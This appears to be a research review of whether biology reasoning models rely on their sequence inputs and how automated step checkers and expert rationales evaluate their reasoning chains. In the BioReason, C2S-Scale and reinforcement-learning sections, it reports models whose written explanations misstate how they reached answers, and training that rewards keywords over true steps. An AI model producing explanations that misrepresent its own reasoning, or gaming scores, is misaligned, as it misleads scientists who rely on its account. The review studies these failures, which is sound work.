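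An error in that first step could make everything after it wrong. Cells read the coding part of a gene in groups of three letters, and each group specifies an amino acid. For example, TGC specifies cysteine. Changing its last letter to T gives TGT, which still specifies cysteine, but changing it to G gives TGG, which specifies tryptophan and could damage the protein. If a model wrote "C to G" when the real change was C to T, it could reason validly from that false premise to a damaged protein, faulty actin and dying neurons.

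An early error about the DNA change would lead to a wrong answer only if the model used that change to work out the disease. In BioReason's chains, the first step gives the changed bases, their position, the chromosome and the gene, and the later steps reason from the gene. The question already names the gene and asks which disease the variant contributes to, so the model can reach an answer without identifying the changed bases.

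Fallahpour and colleagues had reason to think the DNA helped. Their best version answered 98.3 per cent of 290 test questions correctly, compared with 90.0 per cent for a Qwen3 model that received the DNA as plain text and 88.3 per cent for Evo2 without a language model.

### Shuffled and conflicting inputs

Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, tested BioReason and five other models by changing one input and keeping the rest the same. They used versions of BioReason retrained by an overlapping team, because the original study had not released its trained models. The original models may have used DNA more than these versions do.

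One test shuffled the letters of both DNA sequences. This kept the sequences' length and composition but destroyed the order of the letters, including the position of the variant. The researchers also shuffled the amino acids for BioReason-Pro, a successor that predicts protein functions. The third model in the table, C2S-Scale, identifies a cell's type from a list of its active genes, ordered from most to least active. Marker genes here are those more active in one cell type than in others.

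| Model | Change to the input | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason | DNA shuffled | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| BioReason-Pro | Protein sequence shuffled | 0.855 | 0.856 |
| C2S-Scale | Order of genes shuffled | 44.6% | 35.1% |
| C2S-Scale | All marker genes removed | 44.6% | 12.7% |

The BioReason-Pro score is Fmax, which balances missed functions against wrongly predicted ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

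Shuffling the DNA changed 101 of BioReason's 1,449 answers, while repeating the same input changed none, so some answers did depend on the DNA. But 35 answers went from right to wrong and 36 from wrong to right, so the DNA did not make the answers more accurate overall.

Shuffled DNA doesn't resemble natural DNA, so a model might handle it oddly. Fang and colleagues therefore also paired the real DNA from one question with the gene and pathway text from another. In 97.9 per cent of these pairs, BioReason gave the disease that matched the text.

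The question text alone is nearly enough for this task. A table that gives the most common disease for each gene in the training data scored 93.2 per cent on the test questions. Only 165 of the 1,449 questions share their text with another question that has a different variant and a different disease. On those 165, a simple classifier using Evo2's representations scored 73.6 per cent, compared with 70.8 per cent for a predictor that used only the text. BioReason could therefore score well on this benchmark without learning much from the DNA.

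The results may be different where the text reveals less about the answer. In the original study, BioReason also judged whether variants in the coding parts of genes were harmful. Its best version scored 80.2 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for Evo2 alone and 49.0 per cent for the better of two language models alone. Fang and colleagues did not test that task, but they found that three other models relied on their biological representations. When the protein name conflicted with the sequence, one of these models, Prot2Text-V2, followed the sequence 97.0 per cent of the time. Its developers had hidden the name in 80 per cent of training steps, which may have forced it to use the sequence, although the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

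### Wrong bases and right diseases

Fang and colleagues then compared BioReason's written steps with its input, using a program, not a biologist, to search each chain for the stated base change. The variant was a single-letter change in 111 of 145 held-out questions. Of those 111, the version of BioReason trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, stated the right change in 7.2 per cent. The version without this training did so in 3.6 per cent.

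In all 145 chains, the reinforcement-learning version of BioReason wrote that T had changed to C, whether or not the researchers had shuffled the DNA. Because this statement never varies, it cannot explain why the model names different diseases for different variants. The chains also gave a position in the genome, although the input did not contain one, so the model must have remembered or guessed it.

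The researchers also trained new models to see whether teaching BioReason to state the right bases would make it rely on them. One model learned from the usual long chains, while others learned to write a single line naming the changed bases, followed by the disease. The table gives results on the 145 held-out questions, averaged over three training runs.

| What the model learned to write | Length of DNA | Disease right, real DNA | Disease right, shuffled DNA | Bases right, real DNA | Bases right, shuffled DNA |
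|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual chain | 2,048 letters | 90.1% | 89.9% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| One line on the bases | 2,048 letters | 98.4% | 95.6% | 53.1% | 9.9% |
| One line on the bases | 257 letters | 97.0% | 94.9% | 67.1% | 12.2% |

With the usual chains, the model named the right disease in 90.1 per cent of cases but the right bases in only 8.0 per cent, so in at least 82 per cent of cases it got the disease right after failing to state the right bases. *ReasoningFlow* calls such an error neglected if the correct answer appears to rely on it. An annotator using the premise-linked rule might well draw arrows from the false base change to the damaged protein and on to the disease, because the text reads as one argument. The arrows would describe the written argument correctly, but the experiment gives little evidence that the model used that argument to reach its answer.

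The one-line training made the bases the model wrote much more accurate, and they now depended on the DNA. Its disease answers hardly depended on the DNA, since shuffling it lowered their accuracy by less than three points. The model therefore mostly reached the disease without using the bases it had written. The improvement in the bases was also largely confined to variants that had appeared in training. On new variants, the 257-letter model gave the correct bases 14.8 per cent of the time, against 11.1 per cent for always guessing T to C.

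These experiments changed the DNA rather than the written step. A more direct test would replace "T to C" in a reasoning chain with the true change and let the model continue, as Liao and colleagues did with altered numbers in mathematics.

### Functions that the final prediction omits

BioReason-Pro receives four inputs: a representation of the protein from ESM3 (a protein model), the name of the organism, a list of known domains and families from the InterPro database, and a draft list of functions from another model, GO-GPT. BioReason-Pro then writes a chain of reasoning, followed by a final list of terms from the Gene Ontology (GO), a standard vocabulary for what proteins do and where they do it.

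Fang and colleagues tested whether the chain and the final list agree, using pairs of related proteins that differ in one property, such as whether they bind DNA. They gave BioReason-Pro the InterPro entries of the protein with the property, but the ESM3 representation and GO-GPT draft of the protein without it. In 53 pairs, only the InterPro entries implied the property. The model omitted the property from all 53 final lists, even though it repeated the relevant entry in every chain. In 23 of the chains, it also described the property in words that were not part of an entry's name, for example by describing a DNA-recognition module.

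Leaving it out may have been sensible, because the other inputs were evidence against it. A biologist might also mention a domain and then decide that it is inactive in this protein, but would be expected to explain why. The researchers' text search did not check whether the chains gave such a reason. In the wider set of cases where the GO-GPT draft conflicted with the other inputs, BioReason-Pro followed the draft 99.7 per cent of the time. This suggests that the draft largely determined the final list, regardless of what the model wrote in between.

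The developers present evidence that BioReason-Pro does use the protein sequence. *BioReason-Pro*, an article from the Arc Institute, where some of them work, describes a protein with a domain that normally makes it an enzyme. Three amino acids in its active site have changed, and it now serves as a scaffold for another protein. BioReason-Pro correctly called it a scaffold, and its attention (the weight it gives to each part of the input) was concentrated on those three amino acids. This suggests that the model used the sequence for that protein, but attention alone does not show that a different sequence would have changed the answer. Shuffling the sequence changed the predicted terms for 47 per cent of 14,102 human proteins, but the predictions improved about as often as they got worse.

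### True but irrelevant genes

C2S-Scale has the opposite problem, since its answers depend on its input but its explanations mostly cite the wrong part of that input. Accuracy fell sharply when Fang and colleagues removed all the marker genes, but stayed at 44.6 per cent when they removed the same number of similarly active non-marker genes, so the model was using the markers.

They then asked C2S-Scale to explain its choices for 2,000 cells. It cited more than 60 genes per cell on average, and 63 to 85 per cent of these, depending on the tissue, were genes for ribosomal proteins. All cells need ribosomes to make proteins, so these genes usually reveal little about a cell's type. Only 10.6 per cent of the cited genes were markers of the cell's true type, compared with 16.2 per cent expected for genes picked at random from the input. Among the first five genes cited for each cell, 21.6 per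 cent were markers.

An annotator who checked only whether each gene was active in the cell would find few errors, because 94 to 99 per cent of the cited genes were in the input. But most of these true claims do not support the answer. The genes cited first can also make a wrong answer look convincing. In 452 cases, C2S-Scale wrongly chose another cell type from the same collection. Among the first five genes it cited in these cases, 24.2 per cent were markers of the chosen type and 13.7 per cent were markers of the true one.

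The model wrote these explanations after answering, so citing those genes could not have produced the answers. But adding the request for an explanation to an otherwise identical prompt lowered accuracy from 45 to 41 per cent.

### Reinforcement learning and keywords

Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for its final answer without directly rewarding true or faithful steps. It raised BioReason's accuracy from 82.3 to 84.7 per cent, but the resulting model wrote the same base change every time. Fan and colleagues (2026), who introduced the protein-function agent PFUA, found that reinforcement learning on text-only protein reasoning mainly amplified surface keywords. A model trained this way can learn which terms tend to appear in good answers without learning more about how proteins work.

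Outside tools may give the model something better to learn from. *ProtAgent* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to use tools and tested it on PFUA's benchmark. The model scored 54.5 after supervised training and 60.2 after reinforcement learning. However, the score is ROUGE-1, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference text, so a model can also raise it by using more of the expected keywords.

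*Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Reinforcement learning improved its model, SciReasoner, on all three branches of the Gene Ontology. The paper presents this as evidence that the model was not just exploiting shortcuts specific to one branch. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, also rated the chains' biological plausibility higher, at 8.68 compared with 7.83. But a plausible chain can still fail to show how the model reached its answer, and the judge may reward the right keywords. The judge scored fidelity to the input separately, which is closer to what Fang and colleagues tested, but the largest gain was in plausibility.

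### What the biologists preferred

Arc Institute reports that 27 colleagues compared BioReason-Pro's predictions with curated entries in UniProt, the main protein database, and preferred the predictions 79 per cent of the time. The preprint, *BioReason-Pro*, describes the evaluators as protein experts and says the comparison covered 162 proteins. If each protein counted once, the margin of sampling error would be about six percentage points either way.

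Christoph Thaiss's laboratory also tested the model. Arc calls this an independent evaluation, but Thaiss works at Arc and is one of the preprint's authors. His group reached similar conclusions for proteins longer than 150 amino acids, had mixed results at around 100, and found that the model performed poorly on shorter ones. Proteins of 50 amino acids or fewer made up less than 0.5 per cent of the training data.

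A preference is a judgement about which of two texts is better overall. Suppose a database entry makes two true claims about a protein, and the model's output makes nine true claims and one false one. A biologist could reasonably prefer the model's output because it is more informative. A claim-by-claim check would show that one claim in ten was false and identify it, which matters to a researcher about to plan an experiment around that claim. The check would not show that the database entry was too brief to be useful. The 79 per cent figure therefore does not conflict with finding errors in the chains, and it cannot be converted into an error rate.

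Neither method measures faithfulness. The evaluators could judge whether a prediction fitted what they knew about the protein, but not whether the model had used the sequence to make the prediction.

BioReason-Pro's training is another reason for doubt. Its developers had GPT-5 write example reasoning chains for more than 130,000 proteins. They gave GPT-5 each protein's domains, interactions and any existing GO terms, but not its sequence. GPT-5 was therefore often explaining functions it had already been given, and BioReason-Pro learned to write the same way. The preprint acknowledges that BioReason-Pro may have picked up errors from these examples, and leaves open whether it learned biological reasoning or an imitation of it.

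### Judging the chain as an argument

Some researchers value chains for giving biologists specific claims to check, which a chain can do even if it does not show how the model reached its answer. Fallahpour and colleagues write that chains let scientists examine a model's logic and turn its output into testable hypotheses. Arc gives the example of a model that labels a protein a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. The label alone gives a biologist little to assess. If the output also identifies a kinase domain at a specific position in the protein, the biologist can check whether the domain is there and decide whether an experiment is worthwhile.

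Scientists already judge human arguments this way. A biologist may think of a hypothesis because of a hunch or a chance remark, then defend it in a paper with evidence that came later. Reviewers judge the evidence without asking how the author arrived at the hypothesis. On this view, an expert can reject the model's argument because its conclusion rests on the false claim that allolactose makes the repressor bind DNA more tightly, whether or not the model used that claim to reach its answer.

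Much of the evidence against these biological models also holds on this view. An expert can tell by reading that a chain of reasoning is a poor argument if it describes a DNA-recognition module but leaves DNA binding out of its final list without explaining why, and that a list of ribosomal genes is poor evidence for a cell type.

The view works less well when an argument is convincing partly because of what the model appears to have examined. A BioReason chain that opens with a specific base change looks as if the model read the DNA. A scientist who already suspected that *PFN1* was involved might take the answer as new support from the sequence, when the model may have done little more than link the gene's name to its best-known disease. In that case, the answer would add almost no independent evidence, even if every later step were true, because the scientist supplied the name in the question.

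Faithfulness also matters for predicting how the model will answer new questions. A biologist can accept one good argument on its merits, but can infer from it that the model will correctly identify a harmless variant only if the model's answers depend on the variant. Testing this requires giving the model the same gene with a harmful variant and then with a harmless one, because checking more chains for false claims would not show whether the answers depend on the variant.

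## Replacing experts with automated step checks

Training a model to check steps takes far more labels than biologists can supply. For their DC-W2S study of gene regulation, Chan and colleagues generated 351,000 reasoning chains with about 4.2 million steps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that annotators for *LSR-Ben*, a set of science and logic chains with the first error marked, needed about 10 minutes per chain and earned two dollars for each. At that pace, reading every DC-W2S chain once would take 58,500 hours, or about 29 years of full-time work. The biology annotators for LSR-Ben marked only answers to exam questions, so specialists in gene regulation would probably take longer.

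The usual substitutes for expert checking are model judges and rollout labels. A model judge reads the chain and marks its steps. A rollout label depends on how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. Researchers can use either kind of label to train a process reward model, which takes the question and the chain so far and scores the latest step, usually from 0 to 1. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on the human labels in PRM800K. PULSE's probe does a similar job using a model's internal states instead of its text.

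### How DC-W2S labels a step

The DC-W2S questions come from PerturbQA, a dataset based on experiments that turned down one gene at a time and measured the activity of other genes in single cells. Some questions ask whether turning down gene A changes the activity of gene B, and others ask whether B's activity goes up or down. The experiments supply the answers, but nobody has marked the reasoning steps as right or wrong. A small model, Qwen3-4B, generated the reasoning chains using related facts from a gene database and a few similar examples.

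A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then judged each step using three different prompts. The first contained the question, the chain and the known answer. The second added facts from the database, and the third added both the facts and worked examples. All three included warnings against common mistakes, such as confusing correlation with causation or ignoring cell type.

The rollout labels came from three smaller Qwen3 models. From each step *t*, a model wrote *K* = 8 continuations. Let cₖ = 1 if continuation *k* reaches the known answer and 0 if it does not. The score of the step is

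sₜ = (1/K) Σₖ cₖ,

which is the share of continuations that end correctly. Chan and colleagues turned this score into a label of correct or incorrect with a threshold of 0.5. If all three models did this for every step, they wrote about 100 million continuations.

The final label was the majority vote of the three judge labels and the three rollout labels.

### False steps that pass and true steps that fail

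A rollout label measures how often a model reaches the correct answer after a step, so a false step can still score well. Suppose a model continues eight times from step 2 of the lactose chain, which falsely claims that allolactose makes the repressor bind DNA more tightly. Six continuations correctly conclude that enzyme levels rise, using the fact that lactose switches the operon on. Step 2 then scores 0.75 and passes. The model can reach the correct answer without openly correcting the false claim, by ignoring it and using information from its training.

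A true step can be labeled "incorrect" for the opposite reason. Step 1 is the true claim that some of the lactose becomes allolactose. If the model has wrongly learned that allolactose makes the repressor bind more tightly, most of its continuations from step 1 will include that error and end with "falls". If only two of the eight reach the right answer, step 1 scores 0.25 and is labeled "incorrect". The mistake comes after step 1, but a process reward model trained on this label would learn to give a textbook fact a low score.

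The labels therefore depend on the model that writes the continuations. A stronger model will make fewer mistakes after a true step, but it will also recover from more false ones, so a false claim that fails the check with a weak model can pass with a strong one.

The method comes from mathematics, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods. A model that has made a mistake in a competition problem will seldom guess the right whole number, but the PerturbQA questions have only two possible answers. A model that guesses with even odds will get at least four out of eight right 64 per cent of the time, and at least five right 36 per cent of the time. A useless step can therefore pass often, whether or not four out of eight counts as a pass.

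### Consensus scores and filtering

Chan and colleagues knew that their labels were unreliable, so they tried to identify the better ones without asking an expert. Their first score, self-consensus, measures how much the labels for one step agree and equals 1 minus their variance. The variance is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of "correct" labels. Six matching labels therefore give a score of 1, a five-to-one split gives 0.86 and an even split gives 0.75.

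The second score, neighbourhood consensus, is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps in the collection. A language model converts each step into a list of 384 numbers, and a program finds the steps with the closest lists. In a refined version, the neighbours must also come from questions about similar genes. The researchers measured gene similarity from protein sequences or from images of cells in which the genes had been disrupted, among other sources.

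Splitting both scores into high and low gives four groups:

- P1, where the labels agree on the step and on its neighbours;
- P2, where they agree on the step but not on its neighbours;
- P3, where they disagree on the step but agree on its neighbours;
- P4, where they disagree on both.

The researchers selected a smaller set of chains in which each of these groups made up about a quarter of the steps, and they left some groups' labels out of training.

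Learning from faulty labels can work if the mistakes are scattered. Chan and colleagues derive a bound on the model's true error rate. In the simplest case, if a share *α* of the labels is wrong and the model disagrees with a share *d* of all the labels, its error rate is at most (*d* − *α*)/(1 − 2*α*). For example, if 20 per cent of the labels are wrong and the model disagrees with 26 per cent of all the labels, it is wrong about at most 10 per cent of the steps. The model can be more accurate than its labels because it learns the pattern in the correct ones and does not reproduce the scattered mistakes.

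The proof assumes that neighbouring steps have the same true label, which is doubtful in biology. "Allolactose tightens the repressor's grip" and "allolactose loosens the repressor's grip" differ by one word and would probably be neighbours, yet the first is false and the second is true. Requiring neighbours to involve similar genes does not separate them, because both are about the same genes. Neighbourhood consensus also measures only whether the labels for each neighbour agree with one another, so it can be high even when half of the neighbours are unanimously labelled "correct" and the other half unanimously "incorrect".

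Agreement is also weak evidence here because all the labels came from models in the Qwen3 family, which may share misconceptions.

### Choosing the best of eight chains

To test the trained process reward model, Chan and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write eight chains for each question. The reward model scored the steps, and they used the answer from the chain with the highest overall score. The table gives the average F1 over both kinds of question and four cell lines. F1 balances missed positives against false ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

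| How the answer was chosen | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Single chain | 55.1 |
| Majority answer | 57.8 |
| Single chain after fine-tuning on the questions | 60.4 |
| Best of eight, chosen by Qwen3-32B as judge | 50.7 |
| Best of eight, chosen by VersaPRM | 57.2 |
| Best of eight, chosen by a Llama model trained on PRM800K | 58.6 |
| Best of eight, DC-W2S model trained on one label source | 66.9 |
| Best of eight, DC-W2S model trained on several label sources | 68.5 |

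Using the reward model to choose among chains improved on a single chain by about 20 points for predicting whether a gene changes and 7 points for predicting the direction. The reward model had no training data from one of the cell lines, RPE1, but still reached 64.0 there, compared with 53.2 for a single chain. When it chose among chains from a different model, rbio1, that model's average rose from 55.4 to 73.7. General-purpose and mathematical reward models helped little with choosing answers.

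Filtering mainly reduced the number of labels needed and raised scores only a little. With a selection of 100,000 chains, the RPE1 score was about 64.5, slightly higher than with the full set. The next table shows the RPE1 results when the researchers kept only some groups of labels.

| Group | Trained on this group alone | Trained on this group and P1 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 63.4 | n/a |
| P2 | 60.6 | 64.2 |
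| P3 | 57.5 | 64.7 |
| P4 | 52.4 | 64.2 |

The groups ranked as expected when used alone. But adding the supposedly worst labels to P1 helped as much as adding P2, and the order did not hold on another task, BioReason's disease questions. In the version that compared genes by protein sequence, a model trained only on P4 labels chose the right answer 85.2 per cent of the time, compared with 79.0 per cent for one trained only on P1. Consensus may therefore not reliably show which labels are true.

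These results don't show that the steps the reward model approves are true. The judge had the right answer when it labelled the steps, and the rollout labels are by definition counts of right answers. Yeadon and colleagues found in physics that supplying an answer can strongly change a model's verdict on the same reasoning. Chan and colleagues also measured success by final answers, without expert step labels. A reward model could do well on this test by learning which answer is likely for a given pair of genes and scoring the chain accordingly.

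Some of the other results fit that explanation. Scoring a chain by its last step alone, which contains the answer, generally worked about as well as averaging all the steps. Scoring it by its worst step, which should be the best way to catch a single false claim, was generally less effective. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a much smaller one barely changed the average (68.6 compared with 68.5), which suggests that the judge's knowledge of biology contributed little. When Qwen3-32B chose among the eight chains itself, presumably without the known answer, it did worse than a single chain.

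Chan and colleagues report that measures that correct for an imbalance between the answers also improved, which shows that the model was not simply favouring the more common answer. They say the method is no substitute for expert judgement. The study lacks a test in which biologists mark a sample of the steps that the reward model approved.

### Expert rationales as a guide for a model judge

Experts can also write down the correct reasoning once and have a model compare other reasoning with it. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedThink-Bench, which has 500 difficult medical questions with step-by-step rationales by ten medical experts. Two physicians worked on each question independently, and a third settled disagreements.

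The judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the question, the whole chain from the model under test, and one expert step at a time. It outputs yes or no for whether the chain supports that step. A chain's score is the share of expert steps it supports, so a chain that supports three of four scores 0.75. A chain doesn't lose points for ordering or dividing the argument differently from the expert.

Zhou and colleagues compared these scores with experts' grades for chains from 12 models, all now several generations old. With the rationales, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.87 with the experts' grades, depending on which model wrote the chains. Without them, the judge had to determine which steps a question needed, and the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.27. It also scored the chains far too high, with averages of 0.82 to 0.91 across the 12 models, compared with 0.45 to 0.76 from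 the experts.

Experts needed an average of 3,708 minutes to grade a set of answers, or about seven minutes per question, while GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost 80 cents. Experts still have to write the rationales, but researchers can reuse them for every new model.

The judge and the experts agreed less than the highest correlation suggests. On average, the experts gave no credit to about 15 per cent of the steps the judge credited, and the judge missed about 16 per cent of the steps the experts credited. In one case, the judge credited a line of reasoning that the model had tried and later rejected. Very small judges were also lenient. Three Llama models with 8 billion parameters or fewer scored one set of chains at 0.70 to 0.89, while larger judges scored the same chains at about 0.52 to 0.55.

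The paper also gives two descriptions of how the experts graded. In one, they decided for themselves which steps each question needed, and in the other, they looked for the steps in the written rationales. If they used the same list of steps as the judge, agreement with it was easier to reach.

More importantly for early factual errors, the score works like a rubric without penalties, so a chain does not directly lose marks for adding a false claim. The judge is more likely to catch a false claim when it contradicts an expert step, as the claim about a tighter grip does.

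A model can also score well on coverage and still get many answers wrong. MedGemma-27B had the highest reasoning score from the experts, 0.76, but answered only 38 per cent of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had a lower reasoning score but answered 69 per cent correctly. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy alone doesn't measure the quality of reasoning. Another possible explanation is that a chain mentioning more facts has more chances to match an expert step.

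### Planted errors in graduate-level science

To test whether models can replace experts as markers, researchers need reasoning chains with errors at known positions. For GPQA Diamond Plus, another part of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues paired each of 191 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics with a correct and a flawed solution. GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and experts, most of them with PhDs, revised most of these to make the errors subtle enough to deceive a non-specialist with internet access. Each flawed solution had to have a clear first error and end in a wrong answer.

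Five models, all now several generations old, had to judge the solutions and identify the first error. Another model compared their explanations with the experts' record.

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | First error identified | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
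| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

The best models rejected nearly all the flawed solutions, but they often named the wrong error. They also rejected over 40 per cent of the correct solutions, so a rejection by itself was weak evidence of a mistake. A model given the correct solution alongside the flawed one identified the recorded first error 73.8 per cent of the time, which suggests that there was some room for disagreement about which step went wrong first, even with planted errors.

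The results combine biology with chemistry and physics. The task may also be easier than checking ordinary reasoning chains, because every flawed solution ends in a wrong answer, which can reveal that the solution contains an error.

### Biology scores from 2024 to 2026

MR-Ben reports separate results for biology, using errors that arose naturally in models' solutions. Zeng and colleagues combined three measures into an MR-Score: how well a model separates correct from incorrect solutions, how often it finds the first error step, and how often it also gives the right reason. In 2024, without worked examples, o1-preview scored 54.1 in biology, GPT-4o 48.3, GPT-4-Turbo 44.7 and Llama 3 70B 20.4. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had written some of the solutions, scored 3.6. The researchers weighted the three measures to spread the models apart, so o1-preview's score is not the percentage of errors it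 found.

Sun and colleagues provide newer results in LSR-Ben, which includes 399 biology reasoning chains averaging 13.7 steps. The chains came from 15 models answering MMLU-Pro questions. Three biology graduates marked the first error in each chain, discussed disagreements in up to two rounds, and dropped chains on which no two of them agreed.

According to their labels, the first error in 43.5 per cent of the flawed biology chains was a false piece of outside knowledge, like the claim about allolactose. The share was 27.1 per cent in computer science, 19.6 per cent in physics and 13.0 per cent in chemistry. Another 26.2 per cent of first errors in biology were faulty inferences, and 5.8 per cent contradicted information in the question.

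The F1 score in LSR-Ben measures something different from the one in DC-W2S. It combines how often a checker identifies the exact first error in flawed chains with how often it passes sound ones, so a checker has to do well at both to score highly.

| Checker | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | Biology (LSR-Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 49.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 47.3 |
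| VersaPRM | 51.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 33.6 |

Extended thinking raised GPT-5.5's biology score to 58.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's to 62.8. The newest models are stronger, but the gap between the subjects is large. VersaPRM has only 8 billion parameters, yet it did best in biology among the process reward models, probably because it was trained on several subjects. The much larger Qwen reward model was trained on mathematics and lost more than half of its score.

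False knowledge was especially hard for the reward models to catch. The next table covers only chains, from all subjects, whose first error was false knowledge. "Missed" includes cases where the checker flagged only a later step.

| Checker | Flagged an earlier, correct step | Missed the first error | Named it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four process reward models | 14.1% | 67.2% | 18.7% |
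| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 32.9% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 30.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.3% | 15.5% | 50.2% |

The language models identified the exact step with the error about half of the time. GPT-5.5 missed few errors but often flagged a true step first, while Gemini raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. Sun and colleagues suggest combining checkers with such complementary weaknesses.

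A more recent model did better at a simpler task in physics, noticing whether a solution contained any error rather than finding the first one. Claude Fable 5 was the best of the eight checkers that Yeadon and colleagues tested. Without being given the answer, it rejected 73 per cent of flawed solutions and passed 96 per cent of sound ones.

### Dividing the work between software and specialists

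*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, ranks program-based checks above scores from a process reward model. The same ranking makes sense for biology. A program that compares a stated base change with the supplied DNA gives the same result every time, and a reader can see how it reached that result. Fang and colleagues used such a program to show that BioReason usually named the wrong bases, a mistake that a judge looking for plausible biology could easily miss.

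The table uses claims of the kinds found in biology chains to show where such checks stop.

| Claim | What software can check | What a specialist has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The variant changes C to G. | The supplied DNA sequence | Whether the change contributes to the disease |
| Changing TGC to TGG replaces cysteine with tryptophan. | The genetic code | Whether the protein still works |
| This protein has a kinase domain at a given position. | The InterPro entry | Whether the domain is active in this protein |
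| Protein A inhibits protein B. | The link and its direction in a pathway database | Whether it holds in this type of cell |
| Allolactose loosens the repressor's grip. | A database entry or a cited paper | Whether this strain has a normal repressor |
| Nothing else affects the result. | Only the alternatives that a database lists | Whether the chain has left out an important route |

Software should treat a failed look-up differently from a contradiction. If the supplied DNA has a T where the reasoning chain gives G, the claim is false. But a link missing from a database can still be real, so the software should pass such a claim to a specialist instead of marking it wrong.

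*SCI-PRM* (2026) combines the two kinds of automatic check. Its process reward model scores each step of a scientific reasoning chain together with any tool the step used, including the query and the result. This gives the reward model evidence from outside the chain. But its training labels came from automatic judging, so it can still learn to accept a bad interpretation of a correct look-up.

When experts have already agreed on an explanation, a model judge can check whether a reasoning chain includes its main steps. A process reward model can help choose which chains to read first. The evidence does not support using either alone to certify that a step is true, especially when the step depends on a particular cell type or a single paper.

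Specialists would also need to check steps that the software has approved, because reviewing only the steps it flags would not reveal the errors it misses. The sample can be small. If a biologist checked 400 approved steps from different chains and found 40 false, the error rate among approved steps would be about 10 per cent, with a margin of error of three percentage points. At ten minutes per step, the check would take 67 hours, compared with 58,500 for reading all the DC-W2S chains. Steps from research questions would take longer to check, but at an hour each the sample would still take only 400 hours.
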